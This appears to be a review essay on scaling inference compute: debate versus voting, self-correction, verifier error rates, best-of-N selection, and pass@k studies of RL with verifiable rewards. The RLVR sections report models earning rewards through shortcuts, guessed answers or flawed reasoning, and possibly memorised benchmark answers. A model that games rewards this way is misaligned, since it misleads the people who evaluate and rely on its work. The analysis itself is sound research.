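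### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, the revising does not change each copy's expected accuracy.

In their model, each copy holds a positive weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the copy adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every copy that gave it, including itself. Suppose the right answer has weight a out of a total of A, so that each copy is right with probability p = a/A. If n copies answer, np of them are right on average. The expected probability after the round is therefore

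(a + np) / (A + n) = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p

For example, suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 out of 5 on the right answer, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of the five answer correctly, their probability of being right rises to 70%, and if only two do, it falls to 50%. These changes cancel out on average, which makes the process a martingale.

A vote after the debate can be less accurate than a vote before it. If this example has only one possible wrong answer, a vote among the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, the vote is right 66.7% of the time, because a round that goes badly pushes all five copies toward the wrong answer together.

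The proof requires that the copies a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself. This holds when identical copies all read one another, but it can fail when each copy reads only some of the others. More importantly, the proof assumes that copies only count answers, so a sound argument and a careless guess influence them equally. Supporters of debate would dispute this assumption. The theorem shows that exchanging answers is not enough to improve accuracy, but it does not show whether real models benefit from exchanging arguments.

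Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven tests. The best form of debate averaged 73.8%, compared with 76.9% for a vote among the first answers. Without the 100 arithmetic problems, the same debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the vote stayed about two points ahead even without the arithmetic. With three copies of GPT-4, one round of debate came within a point of the vote on all four tests. In every case the debate used more computation, because the vote needed only the first answers.

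The theorem also predicts that the copies' average accuracy stays level from round to round. Choi and colleagues describe their results as essentially flat, but for Qwen on formal logic the average fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, single answers were right 81.4% of the time, while the first recorded round of debate averaged 54.0%. Debate therefore seems to have lowered accuracy in some cases where the theorem predicts no change.

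Unreadable answers can also make debate look better than it is. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0% when the researchers extracted final answers with a method from an earlier debate paper. When they asked the model to state its answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%.

### Confidence, diversity and training

Several papers from 2026 accept the theorem and try methods that don't meet its assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let copies state their confidence and give more weight to confident answers. They prove that if confident answers are right more often than others, the expected probability of the right answer rises. In the earlier example, suppose three of the five copies are right and each right answer counts 1.5 times as much as a wrong one. The probability then rises from 60% to (3 + 4.5) / (5 + 4.5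 + 2), or 65%.

This works only if answers given with more confidence are more often correct, so Zhu and colleagues trained two models to report their confidence and to use the confidence others report. Averaged over the eight scores in their results, debate with confidence beat a vote by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 points for Llama 3.1-8B. But the debate takes 25 answers, from five copies over five rounds, while the vote takes five. The training may also have improved the models' individual answers.

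They also tried to improve the starting point by drawing ten answers and beginning the debate with the five most varied. With Qwen, this raised the chance of having at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%. But choosing for variety can also make the starting point worse. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are different wrong ones, the selected five contain two wrong answers, compared with an average of one in a random five. The proof that diversity helps assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which cases like this make doubtful. Debates that began this way beat a vote among ordinary first answers on most tests, but with both models they scored lower than the vote on the full MMLU test.

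A third approach is to train models to judge what they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a critique step to the theory. After reading the others, each copy also adds some weight of its own. Its expected accuracy rises if the right answer gets a larger share of this new weight than it had of the existing weight. The gain in each round is this advantage divided by the copy's total weight. Because the total weight keeps growing, a steady advantage guarantees a cumulative gain that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

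The copies also come to resemble one another, which weakens the final vote. In the bound that Liu and colleagues derive, five copies whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.7 independent ones. To make critiques useful, the researchers train a model by showing it two of its own answers, which usually conflict, and rewarding it for reaching the right conclusion. They report that this improves single answers as well as debates, which means that training has changed the policy itself and a gain in debate no longer shows what debating contributes. Their vote also uses only the first round of answers.

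*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with independent sampling, using 20 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each. In the debate, four copies of the model answered in each of five rounds, and the score came from a vote among their third-round answers. The independent score came from a vote among all 20 answers. Averaged over eight tests, ordinary debate, with no special training or selection, scored 74.8% and the independent vote 71.6%. A single set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%, accounts for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point difference. On the other seven tests, debate's average gain was 0.8 points.

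This is the most direct evidence here that debate can beat a vote at equal cost, but it depends heavily on one small test. The same paper found little or no gain over a vote for an older model, Qwen2.5-3B. Zhao and colleagues attribute debate's gains to cases where some copy has the right answer but the vote misses it. Debate beats the vote if it recovers or newly finds more right answers than it overturns.

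### Larger gains from refinement

Some gains from refinement are too large to attribute to a poor baseline. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had four models write eight answers to each question. Each answer then went through four rounds of continuation, critique and correction before a final vote. Averaged over five mathematics tests, this method scored 4.5 to 12.5 points higher than a vote among eight unrefined answers.

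Both methods start with the same number of answers, but the refined version makes 104 calls to the model and the plain vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an equal-budget test. A larger vote could probably close some of the smaller gaps, but it is unlikely to close the largest, where Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH-500. In Mirzaei's experiments, a vote among 16 answers never added more than 13.6 points over a single answer.

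Better error-finding does not convincingly explain that gain either. The same procedure without the critique step scored 55.6%, so the critique added only 2.4 points. The starting score was also unusually low, given that an instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 47.3% with a single answer in Mirzaei's sample of MATH-500. Rewriting may therefore have helped mainly by completing or tidying answers that a grader could not read at first.

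Tests on larger models give self-correction firmer support. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. One test used satisfiability problems, in which the model must find true and false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large and from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all five models, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

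The baseline was again a single attempt, but that matters less than usual here because self-correction takes only two calls. A vote between two answers is no more accurate than one answer if disagreements are settled at random. Self-correction was therefore more accurate than a vote with the same number of calls, although the revisions may have used more tokens than fresh attempts would have.

A stronger control would use a program to check two independent attempts and keep any that works. If fresh attempts are as accurate as the first answers, two attempts by Mistral Large would include a right one at most 57.3% of the time. Self-correction reached 65.0%, so the revised answers must have come from a better distribution than the first ones. For Haiku, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the corresponding limit is half a point to three points above the self-correction score, so two independent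 attempts and a checker might have done as well.

Results were less consistent on tasks whose answers are harder to check. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 11.7 points on the open-ended part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while Haiku lost half a point on the multiple-choice part. Revision changed 12.75% of all Haiku's answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. These tests used three calls per question, so the fair comparison would be a vote among three answers, which Stav and colleagues did not run.

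### How far results on small models carry

Only some of the losses in the small-model experiments shrink as models get larger. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the loss from letting a model pick its own best answer almost disappeared, as did the loss from showing it a failed program. But forced retries trailed the vote by more at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion on both mathematics tests. We therefore can't assume that refinement becomes worthwhile at some particular size.

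The evidence from larger models is mixed. Voting matched debate for GPT-4 and for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but both are older models. The successes on satisfiability problems involved newer models, but answers to these problems are unusually easy to check. Verma also mentions work on frontier models in which a coding agent lost little accuracy when it was forbidden to run its code. This suggests that feedback from execution helps less than people expect, but it doesn't compare repair with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

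Task length may matter more than model size. MBPP+ problems require only single functions, so starting again takes about as much compute as making a correction. In a large software project, a correction may change a few lines, while a fresh attempt would repeat days of work. Fresh attempts also rarely succeed on long tasks, because they have to get every step right. Revision's advantage should therefore grow with task length, provided the model can find its mistakes and keep what already works.

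The value of feedback also depends on what information it contains. A failed test on a short function often reveals little that a capable model could not have worked out, and in the comparison with a bare notice of failure, the test details added almost nothing. An error message from an unfamiliar system can contain facts that the model would not produce in any number of fresh attempts. On such tasks, feedback could change the distribution of the model's answers, while resampling without feedback only draws from the same distribution again.

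Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, and two good essays or designs will almost never match exactly. Self-Refine was intended largely for such open-ended work, where a comparison using the same compute needs another way to choose among drafts. Mirzaei's results on mathematics are therefore weak evidence on whether self-criticism improves writing.

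## Choosing one answer from many

Selection can make a system more accurate without changing the model. In the earlier example, the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, but a system that uses a perfect verifier to choose among ten answers is right 97% of the time. Someone who pays for ten answers and uses the whole system benefits from that gain, but a single answer from the model is no more likely to be right.

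Such a gain requires the model to give different answers, because otherwise there is nothing to choose between. Extra randomness can therefore help a system even when it makes single answers worse. Suppose again that flattening with β = 0.5 changes the probabilities of four answers from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18.

| | One answer, original | One answer, flattened | Ten answers and a perfect verifier, original | Ten answers and a perfect verifier, flattened |
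|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer right | 70% | 47% | above 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Top answer wrong | 10% | 18% | 65% | 86% |

When a perfect verifier chooses from ten answers, flattening causes almost no loss if the top answer is right, and the gain if the top answer is wrong grows to 21 points. Real selectors are less reliable, so they capture only part of this gain.

### The limit of voting

Voting needs no verifier, but it can only find the answer that a model gives most often. For example, a model might give four different answers to each of two questions, 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the time. The 40% answer is right for the first question but wrong for the second, where one of the 20% answers is right. The table shows how often voting gets each question right if ties are broken at random.

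| Answers in the vote | Right answer has 40% | Right answer has 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 51% | 16% | 34% |
| 25 | 80% | 7% | 43% |
| 100 | 99% | under 1% | 50% |

The leading answer's expected margin over a rival grows with the number of votes, while the random variation in that margin grows only with the square root of that number. A large enough vote therefore almost always picks the leading answer. If that answer were only two points ahead instead of 20, the vote would need more than 100 times as many answers to be equally reliable.

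Voting helps most when the right answer is the most common one but many samples still give other answers. If the right answer leads with a 40% share, voting can raise accuracy on that question by 60 points, but if its share is 95%, voting can add only five. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as samples are added, accuracy over a whole test converges to the share of questions whose most common answer is right. They also measured this limit on stored samples from small and medium-sized Llama models. The last row below shows a further case, which Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*

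| Model and test | Answers per question | Single answer | Vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 10,000 | 27% | 43% | 98% |

In the MATH-500 case, the vote had almost stopped improving by 64 answers. The right answer had more than half the votes on only 20% of the questions. On the other questions that the vote got right, the right answer won because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

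Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), voting among 64 answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond from 34.2% to 36.9%, yet lowered it on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. These percentages include losses of any size, so a question that falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one that loses 47 points. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also finds that voting helps on easy questions and either has no effect or lowers accuracy on hard ones.

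Agreement among the answers was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. On the questions where each model's answers agreed most, the top answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, the latter close to chance. Bahuguna also measured how strongly Qwen preferred the option it chose over the other options. Across the whole test, strong preferences were more common for right answers than for wrong ones, but this did not hold among answers to the same question. Preference strength may therefore separate easy questions from hard ones without helping a selector pick the right answer to a given question.

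*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that records marking each answer only as right or wrong are not enough to calculate a vote's accuracy, because they do not show whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

### The accuracy of an accepted answer

A verifier can find a right answer that is not the most common one, but it can also accept wrong answers. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all the answers, a fraction pt is right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

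pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers right, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The verifier accepts all 50 right answers and, on average, 47.5 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 51% of the time. If the model draws each answer independently and the verifier judges each one separately, an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first.

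More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept at least one answer. Iyengar considers a system that draws N answers and returns a random one from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system is counted as wrong. Iyengar gives its accuracy as (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = pt and s = pt + (1 − p)f.

| Attempts | At least one right answer | At least one accepted answer | System returns a right answer |
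|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | above 99.9% | 51% |

The system becomes ten times as accurate as a single answer, then stops improving. Only a better verifier or a better model can raise this limit. If f, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, falls from 5% to 1%, an accepted answer is right 84% of the time, and at 0.1% it is right 98% of the time. Harder questions need a better verifier. If only one answer in 1,000 is right and f is still 5%, an accepted answer is right 2% of the time.

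When a verifier rejects a right answer, the model can try again, but this helps only if a later right answer has a fair chance of passing. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, found that 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task. On such a task t is zero, so no number of attempts will help.

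False rejections also lower accuracy when there is only one attempt. Iyengar found that an AI agent solved 32.5% of the real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified with a single attempt. Rejecting solutions that a model-based verifier rated as unlikely to work lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter threw out some good solutions with nothing to replace them.

### Resampling until the tests pass

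Unit tests are a common imperfect verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed the original tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They then used the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether those programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger ones. In many cases, a weaker model's accepted programs were less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so the weaker model could not catch up by resampling, however much compute it used.

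Stroebl and colleagues also found that false acceptances became more common as the number of attempts grew. This is consistent with the formula because the formula describes one question, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose p is 0.5 on half the questions and 0.05 on the rest, with t = 1 and f = 0.05 throughout. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 88% are right. By the tenth attempt, nearly all the easier questions already have an accepted answer, and when a question's first accepted answer comes on that attempt, it is right only 52% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result and reports that human experts who rechecked accepted answers found more errors on questions that had needed more attempts.

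Stopping early can therefore be better, even if computation is free. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only if it is right more than 80% of the time. In the example, that is true on the first attempt but not on the tenth. Stroebl and colleagues found that, at this ratio of harm to good, the best limit on HumanEval was at most five attempts for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When wrong answers were less harmful, the best limit was much higher for some models.

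A later result seems to point the other way. Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, was higher for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval+. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs, even if a larger share of them pass. With t = 1, 97% of accepted programs are right for a model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, compared with 88% for one with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015. Because f varies between models, a verifier's error rate has to be measured again for each new model.

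Asking more judges about the same answer helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar proves that a majority vote among judges raises the accuracy limit on a question only if it increases t by a larger factor than f. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges, and replacing a single judgment with a majority of nine changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, the same change added 4.8 points when the system had 64 answers to choose from.

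### Why the highest score is too high

Many verifiers give scores, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the verifier overrates it, so choosing the highest score favours overrated answers.

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds independent random error of the same size. The highest of 100 scores will be about 3.5 above average, but half of that is error. The chosen answer's quality is about 1.8 above average, which is still much better than a random answer. The best of the 100 is about 2.5 above average.

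Selection does harm if the answers with the highest scores are mostly wrong. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and the scorer has three grades. It gives the highest grade to 1% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, the middle grade to 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the lowest grade to the rest. If the system picks at random among the answers with the highest grade in the sample, its accuracy changes as follows.

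| Answers to choose from | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is right | 30% | 58% | 58% | 26% | 18% |

When only a few answers are sampled, the highest grade seldom appears, and the middle grade is a good sign that an answer is right. As more are sampled, at least one nearly always gets the highest grade, but only 18% of answers with that grade are right. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls even though neither the model nor the scorer has changed, so this pattern does not show that the model got better and then worse.

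A real scorer helps on some tests but not others. Iyengar examined Weaver, which combines scores from many models. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict. The smallest model in Mirzaei's experiments did little better than chance when picking among its own answers, so a model that can produce a right answer may not be able to recognise it.

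### When training with a verifier works better

Verification can also turn the variety in a model's outputs into better single answers if it guides training. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to use a budget of H tokens. The model either imitates n correct solutions from an expert, or writes n solutions itself and learns from marks showing which are correct. Solutions score higher for being correct and for reaching the answer early.

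They prove that, in the worst case, imitation falls short of the best achievable result by at least an amount proportional to H/√n, where H is the token budget and n is the number of examples. A method that uses marks falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between the two methods grows as √H.

The result requires that the original model's solutions to a question vary widely in reward, and that the model have a reasonable chance of producing one better than its average. Variety makes imitation harder because the model has to reproduce many styles and lengths of solution. In training with marks, the same variety helps the model find and reinforce its better solutions. If the solutions vary little, imitation can work well.

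Experiments on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters agreed with this prediction. Setlur and colleagues also found that a simple search with a verifier beat s1, a model trained by imitation. However, the theorem concerns training, so it does not show that an imperfect verifier beats a vote among the same answers. Whether it does depends on p, t, f and how often the right answer gets the most votes.

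### Mathematical searches

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. A computer checks every step of a proof written in the language Lean, which "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct, according to Scientific American. With f close to zero, a proof that passes can be trusted even if the system succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the problem mathematicians meant. Proofs written only in ordinary language lack this protection. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that the correctness of its attempts at ten research problems was hard to establish without expert review.

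A checked proof shows that a system can solve a problem, but not how often it succeeds. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to ten problems, at a token cost of roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, took this as the cost per problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The success rate would be 100% if OpenAI had tried only these ten problems, but 1% if it had tried 1,000.

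In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, using about 130 billion output tokens. Axios reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

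The agents exchanged messages and ran code as they worked, so they were not producing 10,000 independent answers. OpenAI passed useful findings between groups, gave the agents its new proof of a related result, and switched them to a better version of the model partway through. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean and checking it. In this account, Lean was used to confirm one finished proof, not to choose among thousands.

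The result is strong evidence about what the whole system can do, but weak evidence about what a single agent can do. The agents built on one another's work, so the result shouldn't be counted as one success in 10,000 attempts. OpenAI also tried other Millennium problems at the same time, so it shouldn't be counted as one success in one attempt either. OpenAI says the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. To find out how much the greater capability contributed, OpenAI would have to give GPT-6 Astra the same problem, number of agents and amount of computation.

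OpenAI's October release gives more information about how often its system succeeds. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI described 63% of these results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

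Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. The 9% is close to a mean accuracy for that agent if OpenAI tried each problem once, but closer to pass@k if it tried problems repeatedly and reported any success. At least one important result, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure, so it should not count towards the standard agent's rate.

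An agent could also try and abandon many ideas in response to a single prompt, since the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had not said whether the model wrote each proof in one go or through an iterative process. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computation, including failures, for every problem on which it reported a result.

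Even a reliable 9% average would not show how dependable the agent is on any one problem. It might have a 9% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve 9% of them and never solve the rest. Rerunning the agent on the 372 problems it solved would distinguish these cases, because it would solve about 33 of them again in the first case and all of them in the second.

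## Comparing models by whether any of many samples is right

To measure what a model can do at all, researchers often use pass@k, which counts the problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, with k in the hundreds. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will nearly always fail if it gets only one, so it usually looks the same as a model that can never solve the problem. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

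### Why a large k favours spread

Suppose one model always solves 60% of a test's problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first scores 60% however many attempts it gets, while the second scores about 5% with one attempt and more than 99.9% with 256. The first model is better for anyone who samples only one answer, but the second ranks far higher on pass@256.

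On a single problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 256, raising p from zero to 1% adds 92 points to the score on that problem, whereas raising it from 12.5% to 100% adds almost nothing. A model can therefore score higher at large k by becoming less reliable on problems it usually solves, if this gives it a small chance of solving problems it never solved. Flattening the distribution over answers often has this effect.

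A test of whether a model can solve a problem at all also needs a limit on k, the number of samples, because even random text would eventually contain a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and use a maximum k of 1,024.

### What guessing alone can score

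Many mathematics tests are graded only on the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a number picked uniformly at random is right 0.1% of the time. With k independent guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.999^k. The table also shows the chances when there are fewer possible answers.

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 32 guesses | 100 guesses | 128 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
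|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 12% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 28% | 63% | 72% | above 99.9% |
| 30 | 3% | 66% | 97% | 99% | above 99.9% |

On a 30-problem AIME, a uniform guesser with 1,024 tries per problem would get about 19 problems right at least once.

Real models can guess much better than this. Even a failed solution can narrow down the possible answers, for example by showing that the answer is an angle below 90 degrees or a multiple of 12. Models also learn which kinds of numbers tend to be answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that answered a geometry problem with just the number 40 and no working, which was correct and earned the full reward.

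A model may also have memorised an answer. One AIME problem from 2024 asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. Qwen2.5-32B counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners respectively. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right even though all three counts were wrong. The exam took place before the model's release, and errors that cancel so exactly suggest that the model may have seen the answer in training.

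A model can also do worse than a uniform guesser if it keeps repeating the same few wrong answers. If neither of two models can solve a problem, the one with more varied answers is therefore more likely to hit the right number by luck.

Guessing is less likely to succeed on programming tasks with strong tests. If a careless program had a 50% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would pass them all only about once in a million attempts. Weak tests are easier to pass by luck. A formal proof is even harder to guess because every step must be valid, and an open problem has no published proof for the model to remember.

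### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. To test whether RLVR teaches models new ways of reasoning, as many people expected, they compared trained models with their base models (the same models before RLVR). They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and on mathematics with pictures.

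With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva test of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other trained models, chosen because they were strong on AIME 2024, started with leads of up to nearly 30 points on that test, but their base models eventually overtook them.

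Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a set called Omni-MATH, and measured it at several stages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
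| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in mean accuracy and barely changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised mean accuracy on the Omni-MATH test by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, which was most of its total decline.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ones. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Using only two AIME problems, they also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found that the solutions were among the kinds of text the base model readily produces.

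Pass@k can detect when a model gains new ability. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that, unlike current RLVR, learning from a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model can do.

In another experiment, Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained models had simply become less random. They raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched that of its base model. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher. The result rules out only a simple version of the reduced-randomness explanation, because two models with the same average entropy per token can still differ greatly in how many distinct solutions they try.

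### Checking the traces by hand

Because lucky guesses could inflate their scores, Yue and colleagues read the successful traces for every GSM8K problem that a model had solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one trace with valid reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. Guessing therefore explains very little of the base model's coverage on GSM8K.

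The check on AIME 2024 was smaller. Yue and colleagues asked a base model for answers without reasoning, and removed the 12 of 30 problems that it sometimes got right this way, but less than 5% of the time. By their standard, two fifths of the exam could be guessed. On the remaining 18 problems, the base model had seven rare successes. Yue and colleagues set one aside as ambiguous because its trace skipped steps, and found valid reasoning for five of the other six. The trained model had valid reasoning for four of six.

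The base model also overtook the trained one on the 18 filtered problems. That supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion, but with so few problems, one or two lucky answers could change the result. The programming results are stronger evidence because the same pattern appeared on tests that are hard to pass by luck.

### Counting a success only if the reasoning is valid

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k is the wrong measure because base models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. Its alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), are right. It is calculated the same way as pass@k, but using the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

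The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. By ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at K = 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized the answers.

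At least within 1,024 attempts, this contradicts the claim that the base model could already do everything the RLVR-trained model can. But the result does not hold on every test. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model also found valid solutions within a few attempts, so the trained model had little room to do better. On Minerva, training did not improve results. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training set had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

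They also offer a proof that rewarding right answers encourages valid reasoning. Suppose a share c of a model's traces is valid. A valid trace leads to the right answer with probability α, and a flawed one with a lower probability β. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the average reward is cα + (1 − c)β, so the average scores are

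valid traces: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

flawed traces: −c(α − β)/σ

The first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes valid traces more likely on average. Yue and colleagues would expect the same result if training only made existing valid solutions more frequent, so this does not settle the dispute. The proof also applies only to the training problems.

It also relies on large groups, while training often uses only 8 or 16 attempts per problem. Suppose that one trace in 1,000 is valid and always gives the right answer, and that flawed traces are right 1% of the time. About ten of every eleven rewarded traces are then flawed. Most small groups with any right answer will contain only one, reached by a flawed trace, and training will reinforce that trace. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports this kind of damage from training on single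 hard problems. Some of these problems improved the model, but many lowered its accuracy on other problems, sometimes below the base model's. The rewards on the harmful problems often came from shortcuts.

Wen and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they repeated the training. The share of right answers that had valid reasoning rose from the start. But after 180 steps, the model got nearly all of the easier training questions right, and many of those right answers still had flawed reasoning.

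### How reliable the judge is

People could not read hundreds of thousands of traces, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each trace three times. They report results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. The trained model still leads on AIME when traces must pass all three times.

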